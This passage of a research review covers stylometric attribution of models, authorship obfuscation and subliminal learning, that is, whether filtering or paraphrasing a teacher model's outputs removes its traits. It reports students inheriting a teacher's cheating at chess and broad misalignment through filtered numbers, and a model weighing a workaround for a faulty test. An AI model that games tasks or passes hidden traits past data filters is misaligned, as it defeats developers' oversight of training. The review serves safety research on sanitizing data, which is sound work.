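Models are easy to tell apart by developer but much harder to tell apart by exact version. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same briefs. Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all of them. However, Fable 5.2 named the right version for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

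The detectors largely agreed on which traits identify each developer's models. GPT models hedge, point out gaps in the evidence and leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models use dry humor and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models use many intensifiers and mix curly with straight quotation marks. A content filter would not target any of these traits.

For the other eight developers, Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time. The three best detectors wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. They also attributed most texts by the newest Qwen and MiniMax models to GPT.

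One explanation is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic has reported that Zhipu ran a campaign to extract outputs from Claude shortly before GLM-5.3 came out. The other explanation is that a detector that can't identify a new model attributes the text to a developer it can identify.

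Detectors seem to attribute open-weight models' texts to Claude sometimes as a fallback and sometimes because the texts resemble Claude's. For most of the texts they attributed to Claude, the detectors cited few of the traits that set Claude apart, which looks like fallback. The exceptions were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three detectors noted Claude's dry wit in these two models' texts far more often than in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 had also correctly attributed 93% and 77% of the texts by the two previous Kimi releases to Moonshot, so it could identify the style of earlier Kimi models.

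To check the detectors independently, the researchers computed Burrows' Delta, a measure of stylistic distance, from the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. The closer a model was stylistically to Claude relative to GPT, the more often the detectors classified its text as Claude's (rank correlation 0.85). Recent models from several developers share a dense style, which could produce a false resemblance. After the researchers adjusted for this style, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, although about half of Kimi K3's shift towards Claude disappeared.

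Distillation looks like the better explanation for these two models. If so, student models picked up a teacher's style in commercial training as well as in experiments. The evidence is observational, though, because there is no version of Kimi K3 trained without Claude's outputs for comparison. The tests also measured wit, common words and punctuation, not whether the newer models had taken on Claude's values or preferences.

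### Personality and other traits

Results are weaker for predicting an author's traits than for identifying the author by name. For example, Elazar and Goldberg's classifiers predicted race, gender and age only a little better than chance, although their input was vectors meant to hide these traits.

Among traits that even loosely resemble a disposition, personality is the best studied. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) tested whether personality carries over from a person's writing into a language model's answers. They represented each person with 128 numbers, which a small network turned into a prefix for the prompt. They kept the language model's parameters fixed and adjusted these numbers so that the model predicted that person's posts better. The training used no personality labels.

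With a person's prefix in place, the model then answered interview questions, such as one about the first ten minutes at a party where the person knows only one guest. A separate scorer, trained only on posts by real people, estimated personality from the answers. Cho and Cheong compared the estimates with the documented personalities of 360 people who had played no part in training.

The AUC was 0.782 on the four axes of the Myers-Briggs test, such as introversion against extraversion. AUC is the chance that the scorer ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.754 with everyday prompts that didn't mention personality, and it fell to 0.499 when the researchers inserted somebody else's prefix.

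The results for the Big Five, the set of traits that most personality researchers use, were much poorer. The AUC was 0.588 on one collection of essays. On a set of Reddit users, the correlation between estimated and documented scores was 0.164, which accounts for under 3% of the variation. Forum users reported their own Myers-Briggs types, and people who display their type on a forum may well discuss it there too. The Big Five labels came from questionnaires and test results, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well personality can be read from text.

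Even so, this experiment goes beyond detection. Fitting a few numbers to someone's posts shifted a model's answers to unrelated questions slightly but measurably toward that person. The training was designed to cause this shift, with a penalty whenever another person's numbers explained a text nearly as well. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. The scorer might also be responding to the answers' writing style more than to the character they express.

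### Whether deception leaves a trace

Deception is the most relevant case of intent that researchers have studied at length. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) defines it by the author's aim, so that A deceives B if A believes a proposition P is false and tries to make B believe P is true.

On this definition, a deceptive text may contain no false statements, so a filter that checks facts could miss it. If Alice tells Bob she saw Jim in the cafeteria but leaves out that she also saw him leave, she deceives Bob without saying anything false. An internet troll may believe every word of a post and hide only the motive for writing it.

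Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed the research on deceptive writing and found no evidence that deception has a distinct style that holds across subjects. Some studies did well on their own material, and one group separated truthful from deceptive messages with about 80% accuracy, but the cues didn't carry over to other material. The most consistent finding was a link between deception and emotional language, which nine studies reported. Five studies linked deception to frequent use of "I" and similar words, while four linked it to infrequent use. In one pair of experiments, deceivers wrote longer, simpler messages in the first and shorter, more complex ones in the second, though the second result wasn't statistically significant.

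Gröndahl and Asokan suggest a reason for the contradiction over "I". Liars want to persuade, which favours a personal story, but they lack first-hand experience, which makes such a story hard to tell. Which effect is stronger depends on the situation. They conclude that comparing the content of texts detects deception better than analysing style.

Their review predates current language models, which might find subtler cues than the word lists and simple classifiers of the time. But its conclusion already limits what a sanitizer can do, because a classifier trained to spot fake hotel reviews can't be expected to spot dishonest explanations of code. The conclusion is less reassuring about what a student might learn. A student trains on one dataset, so a sign of deception that works only there would be enough.

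### Whether models recognise their own personas

Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested how much one sentence reveals about a prompted model's persona. He prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to play each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each character wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. He then had the same model play each character again, as well as its normal role as the Assistant, and asked it in each role whether it had written a given summary.

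On average, a character claimed to have written its own summaries 78% of the time, and no other character claimed them more often. But characters often recognized a type of author rather than a specific one. The pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, while the dragon claimed 30% of the pirate's. The Assistant claimed 89% of the librarian's and 5% of the pirate's.

These judgements correlated with how predictable the text was. One measure was how much more uncertain the model was about the next word when it read a character's summary as the Assistant than when it read it as that character. The larger this difference, the less often the Assistant claimed the summary (correlation −0.81). For colourful characters such as the dragon, the best predictor was how much more predictable the text was to the character than to the Assistant. G. interprets this as a rough likelihood-ratio test,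 with the Assistant as the standard alternative author.

He also computed the likelihood ratio itself, log p(text | persona) − log p(text | Assistant). Apart from dividing by length, this is essentially the score that Logit-Linear Selection uses to choose training data. The ratio was large for dragons and pirates and close to zero for librarians. This difference may matter for text written with a covert aim. An instruction to be a pirate changes nearly every phrase, but an instruction to pass the tests by any means could leave most sentences as the Assistant would have written them. The ratio for such a text would probably be closer to the librarian's, with only a weak trace of the aim in any one sentence.

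G. did not train a student model on these summaries, so the recognition rates don't show whether a student would learn from them to talk like a pirate or only get better at summarising news.

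## How much of an author survives deliberate rewriting

Obfuscation means rewriting a text so that nobody can recognise its author while its meaning stays the same. Researchers developed it to protect whistleblowers and others who need to write anonymously. Experiments on obfuscation are also the closest existing test of sanitizing, because they measure how much of an author remains after someone has tried to remove the traces. Researchers usually obfuscate some texts and count how often an attributor, a program that picks the author from a list of candidates, is still right.

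### Disguise by hand

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, collected writing from 45 people recruited online. Each participant supplied at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as essays and reports. Participants then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, and another 500 about their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. They got no advice on how to hide their style, and the whole task took about an hour on average.

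The best attribution method used 557 features, most of them function words. With 40 candidates, it correctly named the author of ordinary writing over 80% of the time. According to a survey of text analysis for cybercrime investigations by Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022), its success rate was under 10% on the disguised passages and under 5% on the imitations, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Many participants said they had simply "dumbed down" their writing, and their disguised passages do have shorter sentences and simpler words.

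Part of this fall came from a change of topic rather than from disguise. Each person's existing samples were often about similar subjects, so the attributor could rely partly on topic, which it could no longer do with the essay about a neighbourhood. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the study with new participants and added the control group that the original lacked, whose members wrote the same essay with no instruction to hide anything.

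With ten candidates, guessing would identify 10% of authors. The attributor identified only 37% of the control group, 22% of those who imitated McCarthy and 14% of those who tried to hide their style. So disguise works, but comparing disguised writing with people's ordinary writing overstates its effect.

Peersman and colleagues describe a test in which an attribution program correctly classified five of six disguised documents and 22 of 28 honest ones. The test was small, but it suggests that readers can sometimes detect a disguise even when they can't tell who wrote the text. For a developer worried about intent, detecting the disguise may matter more than identifying the author.

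### Fourteen changes per thousand words

Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, asked how much James Madison would have had to change in the 12 disputed Federalist Papers to pass as Alexander Hamilton. They chose 14 common words that separated the two men's known papers well, and moved the frequency of each just past the point where a paper starts to look like Hamilton's. Paper 49 needed 42 changes in 3,849 words, including six more uses of "upon", nine fewer of "on" and seven more of "to". The average over the 12 papers was about 14 changes per thousand words. Five attribution models, each using a word list from an earlier study, then assigned all 12 papers to Hamilton.

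Kacmarcik and Gamon changed only the word counts, not the text of the papers. In a real edit, replacing one word usually affects the words around it. The editor would also introduce their own habits, which Kacmarcik and Gamon gave as one reason for not editing the text.

The changes also left most of Madison's style intact. They fooled the simple attributors, which depended on a few strong markers, but not a method called unmasking. Unmasking trains a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, removes the features it relied on most, and repeats the process. Accuracy drops slowly if different people wrote the two sets, because their styles differ in many ways, but quickly if one person wrote both, because the sets differ in only a few surface features. When Kacmarcik and Gamon compared the altered papers with Madison's other papers, accuracy still dropped quickly, so Madison remained detectable.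 Raising the number of changes to 25 per thousand words made him harder to detect.

### How automatic methods work

The simplest automatic method is round-trip translation, which puts a text into another language and back so that the translation program chooses the words. Brennan and colleagues found it weak, lowering accuracy from about 65% to 50% for two attributors and from 85% to 75% for one based on choices between synonyms. Translation programs had improved by the time Wang and colleagues tried it. Passing the control group's essays through Japanese reduced accuracy from 37% to 24%, nearly as much as imitating McCarthy had, and German reduced it to 27%. But the programs sometimes returned short sentences unchanged, and they copied misspellings such as "optomistic".

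Attribution accuracy can also understate how much information is left. In an example from an earlier survey by Wang, translating a text into German and back moved the true author from first to third among 17 candidates. The disguise succeeds if only the top guess counts, but anyone looking for the author would still have a very short list of suspects.

More elaborate methods use a classifier to guide the rewriting. An obfuscator called Mutant-X makes many copies of a document and replaces a few words in each with similar ones. It scores each copy on how confidently its internal classifier still attributes it to the true author and how close it stays to the original meaning. It then keeps the best copies, changes more words in them, and scores them again, repeating the cycle.

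*Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether texts rewritten by Mutant-X would fool attributors other than the one guiding the rewriting. The tests used groups of five authors from the Brennan corpus. When the guide was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, the rewritten texts fooled it 93.7% of the time, but they fooled ten other attributors only between 1.6% and 20.6% of the time. Mutant-X had changed the features its guide relied on, and other classifiers rely on different ones. The support vector machine gave most weight to words such as "by", "and" and "was", while another type of classifier gave more weight to the letter "a" and the digit "1".

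Haroon and colleagues then replaced the guide with an ensemble of ten small classifiers, each using 30 randomly chosen features and having one vote. Averaged over all the attributors, including the guide itself, the new texts succeeded 38.0% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the support vector machine and 21.7% for the other single classifier they tried. Even the best version failed more often than it succeeded. The new texts also preserved less of the original meaning, scoring 0.36, compared with 0.40 and 0.42, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A developer who rewrites data until an in-house detector finds nothing is in much the same position as Mutant-X with a single guide.

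### Attributors trained on rewritten text

So far the attributors had learned only from original texts. An opponent who knows that authors use an obfuscator can run it on those authors' known writing and train an attributor on the output. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, using 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers. They obfuscated the posts with Mutant-X and with DS-PAN, which follows fixed rules to simplify sentences, swap synonyms, expand or contract phrases such as "I'm", and delete bracketed asides. The table gives the attributor's accuracy, where guessing would give 6.7%.

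| Attributor trained on | Original posts | Posts rewritten by DS-PAN | Posts rewritten by Mutant-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original posts | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| DS-PAN output | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X output | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Output of both | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Originals and output of both | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Mutant-X lowers the original attributor's accuracy to 44.3%, a larger drop than DS-PAN achieves, but an attributor trained on Mutant-X's output reaches 75.7%, one point below the figure for untouched posts. Mutant-X changed the features that identified each blogger but left the bloggers almost as easy to tell apart. DS-PAN makes larger changes, but it lowers a retrained attributor's accuracy by only about eight points.

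The changes that gave this small amount of protection would also have made the posts harder to read. In one example, Mutant-X turned "Homework is minimal, but the reading load is daunting" into "Prep is minimum, but the read load is daunt".

How much accuracy an attributor recovers depends on which obfuscator's output it trains on. Training on DS-PAN's output raised accuracy on Mutant-X posts from 44.3% to 57.3%, but accuracy on DS-PAN posts fell slightly after training on Mutant-X's output. An attributor that doesn't know which obfuscator was used can recover most of the lost accuracy by training on several at once, as the last two rows show, provided the right one is among them. These older obfuscators mostly substitute words. Language models change far more of a text, so attributors might recover less accuracy against them.

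### Rewriting by language models

In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) asked two language models to paraphrase texts to hide the author while keeping the meaning. The texts were restaurant and business reviews, film reviews and blog posts by 25 people. For each person, the researchers had trained a classifier, or verifier, to decide whether that person wrote a given text. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the verifier misses the person's texts or attributes other people's texts to that person.

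The average F1 of the strongest verifiers fell from 0.94 to 0.63 after OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote the texts, and to 0.50 after the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did. Scores varied widely between people. After Llama's rewriting, the score for one film reviewer fell from 0.99 to 0.00, while the scores for four other people stayed above 0.80. A statistical test supported dividing people into well-hidden and poorly hidden groups for Llama but not for GPT-4, although 25 people are too few to be sure.

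How well rewriting hides an author depends on both the author and the rewriter. The film reviewer whose identity Llama hid still scored 0.72 when GPT-4 did the rewriting. One of the Yelp reviewers showed the reverse, scoring 0.65 under Llama and 0.05 under GPT-4. A developer therefore can't assume that a paraphraser that worked on one source of data will work on the next.

Llama's lead over GPT-4 is hard to interpret because Shokri and colleagues didn't measure how much of the meaning each model preserved. Llama may have hidden authors better by changing what they said. The verifiers were also trained only on original texts, and given Zhai's results, a score of 0.00 doesn't prove that nothing of the author was left.

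Shokri and colleagues also tried telling the model which feature identified each author, so that it could change that feature. This worked better than the general instruction and made the results somewhat less uneven. But it requires a verifier that can already recognise the author, and a developer who suspects hidden intent in a dataset usually has no equivalent.

Desai and colleagues ran a similar test with much stronger models. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the style less identifiable and preserve the content. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name the author from the rewritten text alone. The table shows their accuracy on the original texts and their average accuracy over the two rewrites.

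| Texts | Attributor | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
| Public reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Accuracy fell by almost two-thirds for the private reviews but by less than a tenth, or about four papers out of 120, for the papers. Desai and colleagues say that clues from content survive paraphrasing, which probably explains most of the contrast. A paper describes its authors' own research, and a faithful rewrite has to keep the problem, the method and the results. A review is mostly about somebody else's work, so more of the evidence about the reviewer has to come from style. The researchers didn't test this explanation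 directly for papers. The private reviews also came from only six people, four of them co-authors of the study, so another six might have given quite different figures.

Rewriting protected well-known authors least. For 34 of the stories, Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the author. It named the author for 32 of these stories before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best at naming authors from original texts but was not included in the rewriting test, so these figures probably understate what a current model could recover.

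The same study hints that having a model write a text hides the author better than having it rewrite one. A detector classified 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated, presumably because the reviewers had left much of the work to a model. The attributors identified the reviewer for only 1–4% of these, although Opus 5.5 did so for 28% of the rest. The two groups of reviewers may differ in other ways, and those who delegate their reviews may be less well known. Still, a reviewer who gives a model only a few notes passes on much less than one who gives it a finished review.

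### The rewriter's own style

A language model that paraphrases a text chooses new words, and it has strong habits of its own. In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) measured how strong these habits are by trying to make models write like particular people. He had the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B write blog posts from neutral summaries of real posts by 50 bloggers. In three of the four conditions, he also gave it information about the blogger's style, such as sample posts or a written profile. He then compared the results with real posts using LUAR, a neural network that scores how likely two sets of texts are to share an author.

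Two sets of posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and sets by two different bloggers averaged 0.626. The model's imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against the blogger they imitated. By this measure, the imitations resembled their targets less than different bloggers resembled each other. Showing the model five sample posts and instructing it to match their style raised the score by only 0.024 over giving it no information about the blogger. Scores for a second model, GLM-4, varied more between methods but also stayed below 0.626.

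Sawant tested writing from a summary rather than rewriting, but a model probably also imposes its own style when it paraphrases, since it chooses the wording in both cases. Shokri and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found directly that language models imposed their own style on the texts they paraphrased. Rewriting by a model therefore seems to replace the author's style with the model's. Only training a student model on the paraphrases can show whether the paraphraser passes on its preferences too.

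The model's style also doesn't hide everything about the source. When Sawant compared the imitations with each other rather than with human writing, LUAR identified which ones had the same target with an AUC of 0.918. Bloggers tend to return to the same subjects, which may account for part of this, and the imitations were meant to bring out differences that a paraphrase would be meant to suppress. But the comparison shows that text can look thoroughly machine-made and still retain information about its source, which a detector that looks for resemblance to the human originals could miss.

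### From hidden authors to training data

None of these experiments trained a language model on the disguised texts, so how far their results apply to sanitizing training data is a matter of judgement. Only some of the differences between the experiments and sanitizing favour the sanitizer.

Obfuscation usually protects one text at a time, often a few hundred words long, from someone trying to identify its author, whereas a student model trains on thousands of texts. When Sawant tested LUAR on real blog posts, it distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.76 for single posts and 0.96 when it had several posts by each author. A rewrite that hides the author of one review may therefore do little to hide the common source of 10,000 responses.

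A student is also more like Zhai's retrained attributor than the original one, because it learns from the rewritten text. It can therefore still pick up a trace that rewriting has moved to features an existing detector doesn't measure. The parallel is imperfect, since the attributor was trained on posts labeled by author and a student has no such labels. But if all the examples come from one source, the student doesn't need labels to learn what they have in common.

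A trace that identifies the author to an attributor may not change how a student behaves. The attributor will use any difference between authors, however trivial, because it is trained to tell them apart. Since the student is trained only to predict the next token, it may copy a trace, like the slightly more common phrase in the earlier example, without otherwise behaving differently. How much protection this gives is uncertain, because inferring the author can also help with prediction.

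The developer also has more freedom than the anonymous writer. A whistleblower's letter has to keep its meaning, and every method here works within that limit. A developer can discard a suspicious training example, or keep only the question and have another model answer it from scratch. If the AI-generated reviews are any guide, the new answer would carry far fewer traces of the original author than a paraphrase does, but more traces of the model that wrote it.

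The most important difference, it seems to me, is that sanitizing has to hide an author's intent, while these studies hide an author's identity. This is a difference in kind, and it counts against paraphrase.

Rewriting is best at removing an author's habits of spelling, punctuation and function words, which help identify the author but reveal little about what they want. Purpose is more likely to show in what an author chose to argue, mention or leave out, which a faithful paraphrase is supposed to keep. A fall from 41% to 15% in identifying reviewers therefore doesn't imply a similar fall in how much of their purpose remains. If a model paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's answer to the `min_of_three` task, the hedging and phrasing would change, but an accurate paraphrase would still show GPT-4o-mini considering a workaround for the faulty test before settling on the correct code.

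## Training on filtered text from a model with a known trait

Experiments on subliminal learning go further than the studies of disguise because researchers filter the visible signs of a known trait out of a teacher model's text and then train a student model on the rest.

### Numbers, code and reasoning traces

Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, used lists of numbers written by a teacher model prompted to love owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter, which drops every response that is badly formatted or contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, so no words get through. Gisler and colleagues report that student models trained on the remaining lists named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

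Preferences also passed through code and worked solutions to maths problems, though the strength of the effect varied by animal. Cloud and colleagues then used a teacher they had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned. Students became misaligned when trained on its number sequences, even with the numbers that have negative associations removed, and when trained on its reasoning traces. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) note in *Subliminal Learning Across Models* that a judge model had first removed any traces that might encourage misalignment.

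The trait did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. For instance, a student built on Qwen did not pick up a preference for owls when trained on numbers generated by GPT-4.1.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* tested an outcome filter. Teacher models that favoured a particular animal solved school maths problems, and the researchers dropped every solution that had a wrong answer or mentioned the animal. Across five open-weight models, the probability that a student would answer with its teacher's animal rose by 3.3 points on average, while it barely changed for students of neutral teachers. The effect varied widely by model and type of text. Gemma 3 4B gained 13.3 points from the maths solutions and 2.2 from number sequences, while Qwen2.5 7B gained 0.3 from the solutions and 9.1 from the numbers. Correct answers can therefore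 carry a trait, but a developer can't predict from one model or type of text how much another will pass on.

### Beyond simple preferences

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a skill instead of a trait as simple as a favourite animal. They trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, and removed anything to do with counting or spelling. After training on the filtered answers, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%. When they trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

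They also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that a player can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The rate was 10.9% for the model before training, and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat.

In the chess experiment, however, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest tokens at each position, which hold much more information than the text. In another experiment, the teacher had learned an arbitrary function that turns four numbers into four others, and wrote text containing no digits. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function, while a student trained only on the text learned to reply with four whole numbers, which the original model almost never did, but its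 numbers were no better than a constant guess. The letter-counting result is more relevant to a developer who sanitizes text.

### Faithful paraphrase

Gisler and colleagues moved the experiment to ordinary English and held the meaning fixed. They had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences on non-animal topics, such as how microscopes magnify small objects. GPT-4.1 nano then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times, both with and without a prompt to love one animal, under strict instructions to keep its own views out.

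The first judge, GPT-4o-mini, enforced the fidelity threshold of 0.95, and a keyword filter removed anything related to the animal, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "sonar". As a check, a second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored paraphrases from the dolphin and eagle experiments. It rejected about 2% of those the first judge had accepted, for faults such as a repeated word or an added "Sure!"

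For each animal-loving teacher, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of that teacher's paraphrases. They fine-tuned another copy on 10,000 paraphrases by the neutral teacher. They then asked each student 50 questions about favourite animals, 200 times each. The table shows how much more often each animal-loving teacher's student named that teacher's animal than the neutral teacher's student did.

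| Teacher's animal | Sentences paraphrased | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | unrelated to animals | +19.1 points |
| Eagle | unrelated to animals | +11.1 points |
| Owl | unrelated to animals | +3.6 points (not significant) |
| Elephant | unrelated to animals | +2.6 points |
| Wolf | unrelated to animals | +2.1 points |
| Dolphin | hostile to dolphins | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | hostile to eagles | +12.8 points |

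For the last two rows, the teachers had to paraphrase insults to their own favourite animal, such as a remark about a dolphin's "bloated appearance". Students still came to prefer the animal about as much as they did after training on neutral sentences. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults barely changed students' preferences, so training on text about dolphins doesn't by itself explain the gain.

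A few softened insults passed the filter, such as one paraphrase in which the dolphin-loving teacher changed "brutal predators" to "fierce hunters." But a check of the paraphrases that the two judges disagreed about found only seven such cases for dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases checked. That seems too few to produce an 18-point effect.

A difference in tone is harder to rule out. In the unrelated sentences, the dolphin-loving teacher used "enjoy" eight times and "your" 21 times, while the neutral teacher used them once and twice. Gisler and colleagues didn't test these counts statistically, and with thousands of words to compare, some will be uneven by chance. The neutral teacher also had no system prompt, so the comparison doesn't fully separate a love of dolphins from general enthusiasm. Enthusiasm might favour an animal that is already popular, and GPT-4.1 nano named the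 dolphin about 32% of the time before training. A teacher that loved a different animal would have been a better control.

Gisler and colleagues list further limits. They used one small model as both teacher and student, tested only animal preferences, and did not have people check whether the paraphrases were faithful. Each dataset also contained many paraphrases of the same 1,000 sentences, and more varied sentences might have produced a larger effect.

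The study found that a paraphraser can pass on its own preferences along with its style, even when two judges agree that the meaning hasn't changed. The work on obfuscation had left that question open. But the study doesn't test whether paraphrasing removes an author's trait from a text, because the model with the trait did the paraphrasing. Testing that would require an author with the trait and a paraphraser without it.

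### How numbers can carry a preference

One proposed mechanism, from Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, is token entanglement. A language model computes the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter vector, so making one token more likely also raises the probability of some unrelated ones. A prompt to love owls makes "owl" more likely, along with entangled tokens such as "087". These numbers then appear more often in the training data, and as the student learns to write them, "owl" also becomes more likely.

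If this were the whole explanation, the frequencies of the numbers would be enough to transfer the trait. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing every number in the training data with one drawn at random to match the teacher's frequencies, regardless of position or prompt. Students kept 40–92% of the original transfer in small models from the Pythia family, but only 5–36% in the OLMo family. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across responses removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Frequencies account for much of the transfer in some models, but in others most of it depends on the order of the numbers.

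Schrodi and colleagues left entangled tokens out of the training data and found that preferences still transferred. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a sequence differently. For example, after the same few numbers, a cat-loving teacher might write a 6 where an owl-loving one would write a 7. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded these positions from the loss.

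Neither account explains how training on a few unusual digits makes a model prefer cats. To investigate this, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average change that a prompt to love cats makes to a model's activations. This gives a single direction, called a steering vector. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the direction to the teacher's activations instead of using the prompt, students did acquire it. Training had shifted the students' activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

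On this account, the direction changes the meaning of what the teacher writes, for example by adding mentions of cats, and the filter removes these changes. The direction also has effects that are accidents of how that particular model works, such as slightly different digits, and the filter leaves these in. The easiest way for the student to reproduce the digits is to reproduce the direction, which also makes it love cats. A different base model represents cats by a different direction, so imitating the same digits doesn't make it love cats. This agrees with the theorem on shared starting parameters.

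The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, a preference transferred more strongly through numbers when adding that animal's direction to Qwen's activations had a larger effect on the model (correlation 0.75). The directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred.

A single direction probably doesn't explain all of the student's improvement, however. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the direction that most improved letter counting, and steering the model along it gave 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On strings containing the target letter 11 to 15 times, more than in any of the teacher's training examples, that student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model 0%.

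### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments trained only a small adapter instead of the whole student. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W₀ of the model and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α scales the addition. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts about 65,500.

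Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number sequences at different LoRA ranks. Transfer was weak at the lowest ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and then fell. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, and they concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

Feng and colleagues showed that the rise and fall came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank. Low-rank adapters need larger steps. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased.

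Full fine-tuning needed more data. With 25,800 examples it transferred almost none of the love of cats, but with 500,000 it transferred the trait strongly, as did every rank tested. The additional data had to be new examples, not repeats. At the higher ranks, forty passes over the same 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, but that memorising gets harder with each new example, until taking on the teacher's bias becomes the simpler way to fit them all. Their figures are for the learning rates that produced the most transfer, so they show how strong the effect can get rather than what a typical training run would produce.

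Two other studies found transfer without a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Tang and colleagues observed it in a fully fine-tuned 160-million-parameter Pythia model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studied a model that handles both images and text, and found that the effect on students' answers was almost as strong at rank 256 as at rank 8. For the cat trait, fully fine-tuned students still produced cats more often than the original model. So the claim that LoRA causes the effect seems wrong, although LoRA does make it appear with much less data.

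Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on whether training and testing use the same system prompt, even though neither prompt mentions animals. This finding has held up better. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The researchers also tried a version that names ChatGPT and OpenAI, and an empty prompt. The table shows how often rank-32 students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf. The untrained model did so 8.9% of the time.

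| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf almost every time under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's prompt. The adapter had mostly tied the preference to words that appeared in every training example. When the researchers switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained for cats and eagles.

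Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so their results do not affect this finding. The finding means that subliminal learning is less of a lasting disposition than the headline figures suggest. It also means that the effect is easier to miss, because a developer who tests a model under the wrong prompt may find nothing. The wording of the question also matters. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

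### Transfer between model families

Transfer between different base models is weak or absent when the training text, such as number sequences, has no link to the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron on answers from their letter-counting teacher, which was based on Qwen. The student scored 9.5% and its control scored 9.3%, although the same model reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

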